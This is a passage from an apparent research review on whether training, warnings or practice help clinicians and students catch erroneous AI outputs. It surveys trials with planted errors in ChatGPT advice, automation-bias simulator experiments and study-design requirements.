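An untrained comparison group is necessary because people improve at the test with practice. Suppose d-prime rises from 1.1 to 1.5 in the trained group and from 1.1 to 1.4 in a group that took the same tests without the course. The course then added only 0.1. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, since volunteers for an AI course may already be better at spotting faulty outputs. Woods and colleagues list waiting-list controls for only one of their 27 studies. A third group that receives only a one-line warning would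 show whether the course achieves more than the warning.

Errors should be about as common in a test as they are at work, partly because people tend to search less carefully for things they rarely find. When errors are rare, scoring individuals is impractical. If one output in 50 is wrong, a clinician would have to read 1,000 outputs to see 20 errors, and even then someone who catches 60% in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 8 to 16. A study can instead pool results from many clinicians. With 200 clinicians per group, each reading 50 outputs that include one error, it could fairly reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in the share of errors caught. The wrong output should vary from person to person, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually easy or hard case.

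The errors should also be unannounced. Waldock and colleagues asked students whether GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, which prompted them to look for mistakes. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the advice had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check it. Both probably made students more careful than they would be on a ward, where nobody reminds them to check. A more realistic test gives participants a routine task, such as signing a note or deciding whether to call a doctor, and infers from the result whether they caught the error. Participants can agree beforehand to join a study that withholds some details, and learn about the errors at the end.

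Finally, researchers should test people again after a delay, perhaps three months, because learners who have just spent an hour discussing AI's mistakes will be looking for them if tested the same day. The retest should use new cases and include a kind of error that the course didn't cover, to show whether learners can do more than recognize the examples they practiced on. Participants shouldn't get the correct answers to the first test until after the retest, because that feedback would train the comparison group too.

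## Does training change how clinicians respond to faulty outputs?

Nobody knows yet whether training changes how clinicians respond to faulty outputs, because no published study seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training and then tested both groups on outputs known to be right or wrong. In the closest trials, every doctor had taken a course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. Several other studies report better scores after training, but the AI itself could have caused the improvement.

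### Wrong advice for trained physicians

The most informative trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, led by researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

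Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and states that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

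For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the faulty advice. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025) allotted at most two points to the final diagnosis and the rest to the list, the findings and the next steps. A physician who chose the wrong disease could still score fairly well, so the researchers also reported the final diagnosis separately.

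| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These intervals come from the preprint. The adjusted differences are larger than the raw differences (11.6 and 14.4 points), so their exact size depends partly on the statistical model, but the loss is substantial with or without adjustment.

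The averages also understate how much scores fell when the advice was wrong, because they include three cases in which both groups saw the same correct recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the whole difference came from the other three, where the loss would be about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in the final diagnosis. They may not have done equally well, because a physician who spotted one planted error might have started to distrust the correct recommendations too.

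About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Wrong recommendations couldn't mislead the rest, so their effect on the physicians who read them was probably even larger than the overall result.

However, the Pakistani trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI. A physician who receives wrong advice loses the help that right advice would have given, and may also abandon a correct diagnosis. The trial's 14-point difference could come mostly from either effect. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment with Australian students, lost help accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between correct and incorrect advice, and harm for a third.

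### What the missing comparison would show

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not remove the effect of wrong advice, but it can't show whether training reduced it. These physicians lost 14 points when given wrong advice. If untrained physicians would have lost 25, the course prevented nearly half of the damage, a very large benefit for 20 hours of training. If they would also have lost 14, the course made no difference. If they would have lost only 8, the course made physicians easier to mislead, perhaps because hours of successful practice with ChatGPT had taught them to rely on it.

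The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, from research on older kinds of automation, that training does not prevent automation bias. But training might still reduce the bias, and a hospital deciding whether to pay for a course needs to know whether it does.

The obvious remedy is a four-group trial in which trained and untrained physicians each receive either error-free or flawed advice. A rough calculation from the preprint's margin of error suggests that detecting whether a course had halved a 14-point loss would take about 60 physicians per group, or 240 in all. Adding only 44 untrained physicians to the original design would therefore probably detect only a very large benefit.

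Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They pointed out that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a senior colleague, is also more likely to get the case wrong. On this view, the trial measured how bad information affects diagnosis, and calling the effect "automation bias" overstates the finding.

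The trial can't show whether people defer to a computer in particular. To test that, the researchers would have had to present the same wrong recommendations to another group as a colleague's opinion. If the losses were equal in both groups, the source would not matter.

The objection mostly affects what a course should contain. If misleading information has the same effect whether it comes from a person or a machine, a lecture on how language models work may be less useful than practice in comparing any suggestion with the findings in the case. Hospitals would still have to worry about faulty outputs, because a doctor who accepts one can harm the patient however the mistake is classified.

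### The same group's other trials

An earlier trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of LUMS tested whether trained physicians benefit from AI at all. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 60 physicians joined and 58 finished. After training, they had 75 minutes to diagnose up to six cases, using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus ChatGPT-4o. The average reasoning score was 71.4% with the AI and 42.6% without it, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

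According to LUMS, all of these physicians had 20 hours of training, which included how to recognize when the AI is wrong. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), describes two groups that differ only in access to ChatGPT and mentions no planted errors. The 27.5 points therefore measure how much ChatGPT helped trained physicians, not the effect of training, and untrained physicians might have gained just as much.

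Training may not explain why scores rose more in this trial than in the GPT-4 trial described earlier, in which access to the model raised doctors' scores only from 74% to 76%. The physicians in Pakistan scored 43% without AI, so they had far more room to improve.

The earlier trial hints at how physicians relied on the AI. ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians using it, so they must have ignored or altered some good advice, or failed to get it from the model. They also outscored the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. The physicians may have been catching these omissions, which would be the kind of error detection clinicians most need. But some of the 31% could equally be ordinary variation in scores, since nobody recorded whether the physicians noticed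 particular mistakes.

A third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether trained physicians do better when told which recommendations to doubt. The 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The trial's listing on DecenTrialz specifies at least 10 hours of training, including hands-on practice in evaluating content.

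Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and then, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green-to-red traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The cues therefore helped people who had already taken a course, which is further evidence that the course had left them room to improve. But Qazi and colleagues report a single score across all six cases, so the improvement could have come from physicians rejecting more of the wrong recommendations, accepting more of the right ones, or both. The improvement also isn't evidence that the physicians themselves became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because the three other models were doing that for them.

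Testing with planted errors may also make this method look more effective than it is. When a researcher inserts a mistake into ChatGPT's answer, three other models that answer correctly can easily flag it. But if ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green despite the error.

### Students before and after a chatbot

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them practice on a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted the chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

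Shortly after a lecture on AI's limitations, students' accuracy rose overall. It improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94, so more than a quarter of those whose accuracy changed did worse. Students who had done badly at first gained the most, though some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful AI influence from harmful influence, because those who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than other students did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a student who moved to a worse ranking after reading the chatbot's answer would be right to call the chatbot influential. To test their conclusion, the researchers would need to ask students whether the AI had helped.

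A worse ranking also doesn't prove that the chatbot was wrong, since a student can misunderstand a sound answer. Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether it helped. Without it, 40 students might have got worse, or still 26. The exercise used a single case, so it is unclear how the same students would have done with another. The experiment would be easy to improve. A school could use a chatbot answer that contains a known error, and give the case to half the class before the lecture and to the other half after it.

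Other courses let students practice checking outputs without testing whether they had learned to do it. The three-hour workshop in *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* included about 25 minutes on appraisal and verification, in which students compared ChatGPT's outputs with UpToDate and DynaMed, two clinical reference tools. This is close to what a doctor should do at work. But the evaluation used questionnaires before and after the workshop and did not count the discrepancies students found. Waldock and colleagues counted how often participants correctly judged chatbot answers as right or wrong, but did not train them first.

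### General practitioners with a new tool

The largest training study included no deliberately wrong outputs. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi et al., 2026) enrolled general practitioners and internists from 39 countries, 326 of whom finished. Participants took a multiple-choice test on diagnosis, treatment and patient counseling, watched a 90-minute online course, and then took a second test of similar difficulty. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the number who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 21 to 191.

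The physicians took the first test without AI and the second with ChatGPT. By then they had also taken the course and gained practice from the first test. The researchers chose GPT-4 partly because it does well on medical exam questions. The whole gain could have come from the model, and the study cannot separate the model's effect from the course's.

The course told physicians to evaluate the AI's outputs and reasoning carefully instead of just accepting them, and GPT-4 presumably got some questions wrong. But the main results are final scores, pass rates and times, which don't show how often physicians rejected the model's wrong answers or overruled its right ones. A score for GPT-4 alone on the same questions would have helped by showing whether the physicians improved on the model or copied most of its answers.

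The second test took two minutes longer on average. Physicians could have spent the extra time checking the AI's answers or typing in the questions, so the timing is also inconclusive.

After training, physicians were more confident in AI's accuracy and more willing to use it. Whether that is good depends on how well they now use it.

Only 19.6% of the 1,665 eligible physicians completed the study, and they may have been unusually keen. Qunaibi and colleagues did not use a control group, which they considered impractical because the course motivated people to take part. A waiting list would have provided a control group while still giving everyone the training. Half of the physicians could have taken the AI-assisted test before the course and half after it.

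### Nurses, radiologists and pharmacists

Among studies of nurses, *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* comes closest to addressing this question. It examined how 87 nurses on 16 Romanian hospital wards used a working AI system that warned of patients whose condition might be getting worse. Thirty-seven had already been trained in AI governance, the rules and responsibilities for using such systems. Of these, 26 (70.3%) used the system in line with the hospital's procedure, compared with 18 of the 50 nurses without this training (36.0%).

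The trained nurses were also more likely to report discordant outputs routinely. That is a rare piece of evidence on reporting.

The study did not assign nurses to training at random. The two groups were similar in age, experience and workload but differed in their qualifications, attitudes to AI, confidence with digital tools, and how far their wards supported good governance and gave feedback from audits. A well-run ward may both send its nurses on courses and make sure that they follow the procedure, so training and compliance could be correlated even if the course had no effect. The 87 nurses were only 28% of those employed on the wards. Following a procedure is also a different skill from noticing that a score is wrong, since a nurse can complete every required step for a false alert.

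ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of AI Critical Appraisal Training on Critical Thinking in Nursing Students* describes a planned randomized trial at Chengdu Medical College in China that was not yet enrolling. Whole classes will be randomly assigned either to use AI to analyze cases and mark the AI's errors, or to spend the same amount of time on ordinary case-based teaching. This comparison is fairer than any of those above because extra teaching time could not explain a benefit.

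The planned measures are less promising. The trial's summary on Syfrah lists a critical thinking inventory, an AI literacy scale and a clinical reasoning scale. None of these measures how many errors a student catches in an AI output, although one group will be marking such errors in their lessons. The researchers could easily add a direct test by giving both groups the same set of correct and faulty outputs at the end. If only a few classes take part, the researchers will also need to allow for differences between teachers, because one excellent teacher could make either method look effective.

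Radiology has some of the best experiments on how wrong advice misleads people, but it seems to have no published trial comparing readers who were taught about AI errors with readers who were not. Pharmacy appears to have none either. Both fields could run such a trial fairly easily, since a radiology department already has images with known diagnoses and a pharmacy school can write a prescription summary with a wrong dose in an afternoon.

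### A warning in place of a course

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the kind of standing reminder that some hospitals may hope can replace training. In their randomized trial, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then change their answer. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

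Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Unlike the studies of courses, this one has a proper comparison group, so it can test the effect of the intervention itself. But the estimate is imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

The researchers deliberately wrote cases with features of both diagnoses, so the advice was also not wrong, and a student could follow or reject it without necessarily making a mistake. The trial shows how readily students took advice, but not whether they could tell good advice from bad.

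Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the warning failed because the students relied so little on ChatGPT's advice to begin with. They kept their first answer in about 85% of cases and gave the advice half as much weight as people did in earlier research. Students who have already committed to a diagnosis may have little over-reliance for a warning to reduce. The same warning might work better, or at least differently, for a doctor who reads the AI's answer before making a diagnosis.

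The warning may have made students more likely to explain why they disagreed with the AI. Of the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning gave a reason, compared with 51% of those without it, though the difference could be due to chance (P = .059). Such an effect would be useful because supervisors can learn a lot from written reasons and can discuss them more easily than unexplained disagreement.

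### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians might learn to recognize faulty outputs without a course if they use a tool for long enough and see what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, under conditions much better for learning than those on a ward. Their experiments included no teaching, but they are relevant to what a course should ask learners to do.

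In the first of their two experiments, described earlier, doctors kept trusting an AI's useless labels for how sensitive patients were to a drug. The 105 doctors, who averaged 13 years' experience, saw 60 imaginary patients, 30 with each label. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

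The doctors' choice of whom to treat may explain much of their mistake. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 20 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and to only 10 others, and 70% of each group recover on average. The doctor would see about 14 recoveries in the first group and 7 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels even though the recovery rates are the same. To notice the error, the doctor would have to compare rates instead of counting recoveries, and keep giving the drug to patients whom the AI had described as poor candidates.

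In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone. The doctors again trusted the labels, and they also failed to realize that the drug didn't work.

These doctors knew nothing about the patients except the label, so they could not use their clinical knowledge, and nobody had asked them to audit the AI. A real doctor has more information but sees outcomes weeks later or never. If immediate feedback on 60 patients wasn't enough for these doctors to notice that the classification was worthless, adding more cases to a course is unlikely to be enough. Learners probably need someone to show them the recovery rates for each label side by side.

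### Whether anything lasts

Even if a course improves detection at first, clinicians may soon go back to signing drafts without checking them. None of the studies above retested clinicians' detection of faulty outputs after a delay.

Testing learners again months after training is feasible. In *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education*, medical students attended four weekly two-hour sessions, where they answered difficult multiple-choice questions, entered their reasons into ChatGPT, and revised their answers after its feedback. They took supervised tests immediately afterward and again one and three months later.

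Those tests measured higher-order learning, such as analyzing a problem, not whether students could catch ChatGPT's mistakes. The design also makes it hard to attribute any lasting benefit to the tutorials. Half of the groups began a week after the others, but all had finished the course before the one-month test, so no untrained group remained for comparison. A school could use the same test schedule to measure how well students retain the ability to detect errors, but it would have to leave one group untrained for the full three months.

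### How the studies compare with a fair test

The table covers the completed studies and four of the requirements for a fair test: errors that researchers can identify, a randomly assigned group without the training, a measure of what people decide without AI, and a retest after a delay.

| Study | Known wrong outputs | Random untrained group | Decisions without AI | Delayed retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
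| Pakistan, 44 physicians | Yes, in three of six cases for one group | No | No | No |
| Pakistan, 58 physicians | No | No | Yes, in one group | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians | Yes, in three of six cases | No | No | No |
| Hayden and colleagues, 185 students | No | No | Yes, before using the chatbot | No |
| Qunaibi and colleagues, 326 physicians | No | No | Yes, before the course | No |
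| Romania, 87 nurses | No | Untrained group, but not random | No | No |
| Kıyak and colleagues, 186 students | No, the cases were ambiguous | Yes, but for a warning instead of a course | Yes, before the advice | No |
| ChatGPT tutorials | No | Only a group that started a week later | A baseline test before the tutorials | Yes, but not of error detection |

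## What do experiments outside clinical practice show about warnings, tutorials and practice with failures?

People who have experienced an automated aid's failure make fewer errors when it fails again, but mainly if it fails in the same way. Warnings that AI makes mistakes have had weaker and less consistent effects, and an exercise in finding a model's errors did not help people use its advice. The participants were engineering students, other university students and paid online volunteers, not clinicians. But most of the experiments included a comparison group that did not receive the intervention, which the clinical studies rarely did.

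### Practice with failures in a simulator

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this kind of practice with a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally controls the cabin's air automatically, but a valve may leak or a sensor may break. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which appears for ten seconds. Checking takes time away from their two side tasks, one of which is recording a reading every minute.

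The aid can miss a fault, which may lead to an omission error, or name the wrong fault, which may lead to a commission error.

In an early experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some operators to a decision aid's failures during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that operators without this experience were more inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. About 21% of all the operators followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid eventually gave one.

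Also in 2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared experiencing a diagnostic aid's missed alarms with only being told that it might fail. The experimenters told all participants, 23 engineering students in the final analysis, that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other. Students received feedback on fault detection after each training unit so that the first group would realize what the aid had missed.

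The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The second group had also been checking the system more often when there was no alarm, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

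When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, the error rates were almost the same, at 22% and 18%. By then, the students who had only heard about failures had experienced one, and that single missed alarm seems to have helped them more than the warning. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, although the first gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

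For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. The two groups made almost equal numbers of errors, so practice with missed alarms had not helped students catch a wrong diagnosis.

### Why the benefit was so specific

To catch a missed alarm, an operator has to look at the readings when nothing seems wrong, whereas catching a wrong diagnosis means checking after an alarm whether particular readings fit the fault the aid has named. Students who had experienced missed alarms had a reason to do the first check more often, but no new reason to do the second, because every diagnosis they saw in training was correct. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis.

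Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite training. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms. The second finding fits the same explanation, but it is weaker evidence because it came from an exploratory analysis.

Such specific trust is sensible. If an aid has sometimes failed to raise an alarm but has always named faults correctly, a student has reason to distrust the absence of an alarm but not the aid's diagnoses.

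### Can training prevent automation bias?

The largest of the simulator experiments had 88 engineering students. They first spent about four hours learning to identify and manage faults without the aid, and then had to pass a test. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, states that all the students heard that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

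Nine of the 44 students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). Both groups had received the warning, so the difference shows what experience added to it. General suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the lower error rate, since students could use the readings to check whether a diagnosis was right.

Trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but students did not check less as their trust returned. Students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, on average, compared with 92% for students who had not. A course might therefore affect checking for longer than it affects trust. But the longest sessions lasted about two hours, which is too short to show whether the effect on checking would last through months of routine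 work.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the simulator studies. The studies' results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate," because some students made commission errors even after experiencing a wrong diagnosis. The review also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which fits these results because practice gives people little reason to check an aid unless they see it fail. The review is therefore a good reason to doubt that a course can make clinicians immune to wrong advice, but not to assume that no course can help.

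More checking would not have prevented every error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing," and it supports the attentional account of automation bias.

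Their first experiment, with 56 students, gave a similar result. Eighteen followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, 11 of them after opening all the readings that could have shown it was wrong. Only the students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. A hospital's log of which screens a doctor opened would therefore be weak evidence that the doctor had checked an output. A teacher could learn more by hiding the screen and asking the doctor to recall a reading, such as the blood pressure.

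### Tutorials about machine learning

Courses for clinicians often start with concepts instead of failures. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) took this approach with 605 participants, using interactive simulations in which learners tested hypotheses about an AI's behavior. They assessed whether participants learned concepts such as fairness, bias in language models and representative datasets. Someone could learn these concepts and still accept a model's wrong answer. Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance* examines how people use a model's advice.

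*Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that knowledge of AI did not reliably protect people from following wrong recommendations. Participants followed them on tasks they could usually do correctly alone, even when on-screen information indicated that the system had very low confidence and they had the expertise to understand it. This happened at all five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning. The study compared people who already differed in expertise, so it can't show what effect a course would have had. It does suggest that people can understand a confidence score without acting on it.

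He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, gave people practice in finding a model's errors. Their 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the model's advice with influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. The model was right on eight of every ten reviews.

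Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise with eight more reviews. The model's advice was wrong for half of the eight. Participants in these three groups judged whether the advice was correct, adjusted any highlights they thought misleading, and then received feedback on both. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

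| Measure | Before debugging | After debugging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Accepted the model's correction when their own first answer was wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own first answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The exercise was meant to help participants accept more of the model's corrections and resist more of its mistakes, but both figures went down. Acceptance of corrections fell most in the group that saw the model's worst examples first, from 43% to 29%, and He and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little.

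That explanation is plausible but unproven. The change in reliance did not differ significantly across the four groups, one of which had not done the exercise. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. They underestimated the model from the start, guessing that it was right about six times in ten, and their estimates barely changed after debugging. The experiment gives no evidence that the exercise helped, but it does not firmly establish that the exercise did harm.

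The most likely reason that experience of failure helped in the simulator but not here is that the engineering students had a dependable way to check the aid. If it diagnosed a leaking valve, they could check the gas flow to see whether it was right. Someone reading a hotel review has only a few guidelines and some highlighted words, which may themselves be misleading. That person can know that the model makes mistakes without knowing which reviews it got wrong. If this explanation is right, a lesson that shows a model's mistakes should also teach learners how to check its next answer.

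### Warnings in a fictional diagnosis task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. They first practiced with feedback. An AI then recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and got 10 wrong. Its mistakes were systematic. In the first experiment, it was wrong whenever 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light, and right for every other mixture. Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake.

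The first experiment had 175 university students in three groups. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave the third group no figure. The second experiment recruited 198 people online and gave half of them a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated that comparison and added a group that received the warning but never used the AI.

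The table covers only the kind of sample the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment combine two versions of the task.

| Group | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the later samples, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned | About 17% | About 14% |
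| Experiment 2: not warned | About 30% | About 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warned, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging, though the results of the first are less clear. In the second, warned participants made a little more than half as many errors as the others, both with the AI and afterward. In the first, students told "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those given no figure, but only in the second half of their work with the AI. They did not differ significantly from students told "80% correct", so the experiment doesn't establish that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy.

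Knowing how often the AI failed was not enough, because the students needed to notice which samples it got wrong. The students given no figure estimated afterward that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%, but they had followed more of the wrong ones than either of the other groups.

In the first experiment, the warnings apparently did not make people reject good advice, since the three groups made similar numbers of errors when the AI was right. But participants could see the correct answer in most samples, so they had little reason to reject correct advice. Vicente and Matute also cite research in which an explicit warning about bias reduced people's trust in a fair model.

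The third experiment is the most important because it included people who worked without AI. They made errors on only 4% of the samples in question, compared with 35% for people who used the AI without a warning and 32% for those who received one. The warning therefore removed about a tenth of the extra errors made with the AI, and even that small difference could be due to chance. The same warning had seemed to work well in the second experiment, so its true effect is uncertain.

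The later samples are harder to interpret. Unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the tendency to copy the AI's mistake. However, the direct test of the warning is the comparison between warned and unwarned participants, and their error rates (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly. Warned participants also made more than twice as many errors as people who had never used the AI. The warning may have helped, but it probably did not restore the accuracy people would have had without the AI.

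Some participants also applied the AI's mistake to samples the AI had never shown them. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely to follow its bias when dark and light cells were equally common, so that neither diagnosis was correct. The warnings in the first two experiments did not significantly affect these judgments.

### What might carry over to clinicians

The finding most likely to apply to clinicians is that practice mainly helps people catch the kind of error they practiced on, because different errors require different checks. Practice in finding invented examination results in scribe notes may not help a resident notice a missing allergy. A nurse who has seen many false sepsis alerts may become better at questioning alerts but no better at noticing a sick patient who hasn't triggered one. Seeded-error sessions should therefore include every kind of error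 that learners are supposed to catch. The direct evidence comes from very few students, but adding a second kind of error to a lesson takes little extra work.

Experiencing a failure will probably also teach clinicians more than hearing about one, provided they find out that it was a failure. In the simulator, participants could tell a repair was wrong because a red light stayed on. Doctors rarely get such a signal, so ordinary use of a tool can't replace practice that includes feedback. Such practice would do little to help clinicians recognize failures that they can't see in a single case, such as those caused by a proxy label.

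The hotel-review experiment is a poor guide to how clinicians would respond to similar training, because clinicians have domain knowledge. Participants in the experiment were right only 64% of the time, even with advice from a model that was 80% accurate. A cardiologist checking an AI's reading of an ECG has much better evidence to work with, and is more like the engineering students who had learned to diagnose faults before they received the aid. The hotel-review result may be more relevant to a doctor using a tool outside their own specialty.

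Domain knowledge doesn't guarantee protection, though. Vicente and Matute's participants could do their simple task almost perfectly alone, yet many followed the AI when it was visibly wrong. They may have been less careful than a doctor would be, because they had no professional responsibility for the answer and no real patient to worry about. But a doctor may hesitate to overrule software if that means taking the blame for a mistake.

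The simulator results are probably too optimistic for clinical practice, because the students had side tasks but less time pressure than clinicians. Even so, those in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment checked complex faults less completely than simple ones, especially when the aid did most of the work. They tended to skip the parts of the check that required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. Clinicians are likely to skip laborious checks too, so they are more likely to keep using a 20-second routine on a ward than a five-minute one.

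A hospital shouldn't count a warning as training, although warnings are easy to give and the evidence doesn't rule out a small benefit. In the trial described earlier, reminding medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no clear effect. Vicente and Matute cite a pilot study of radiologists reading mammograms as evidence that encouraging negative attitudes to AI does not consistently stop people from accepting wrong advice.

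Clinicians may also learn a tool's mistakes and repeat them when working without it. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about blocked kidneys in children. One case study can't show how common this is, but it gives hospitals a reason to test clinicians without the tool as well as with it. If a tool has a systematic fault, switching it off may not be enough, and the people who used it may need to practice on the cases it got wrong.

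## How far can trained clinicians be relied on to catch errors?

Trained clinicians catch some faulty outputs, but hospitals can't rely on them to catch every one. When errors are rare, even a clinician who catches most of them may reject many more sound outputs than faulty ones. In one experiment, doctors often followed an AI that was wrong every time. Experts disagree about whether to put more effort into teaching clinicians or into the design of tools, the order in which people work, and monitoring by hospitals and developers.

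### Training or better systems

Stanford Medicine (2025) summarizes the case for training in a report from the JAMA Summit. It predicts that AI literacy will soon be as fundamental as anatomy or pharmacology, because clinicians will have to know when to trust an algorithm and when to challenge it.

A stronger argument for training is that only the person treating the patient can see some errors. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, describes several layers of governance. Regulators can review a product and hospitals can test it locally, but much of the work falls to "the individual provider in the room," who presumably knows the patient. In the earlier example, an audit might eventually have found the false apixaban entry, but only the resident could have corrected it before signing.

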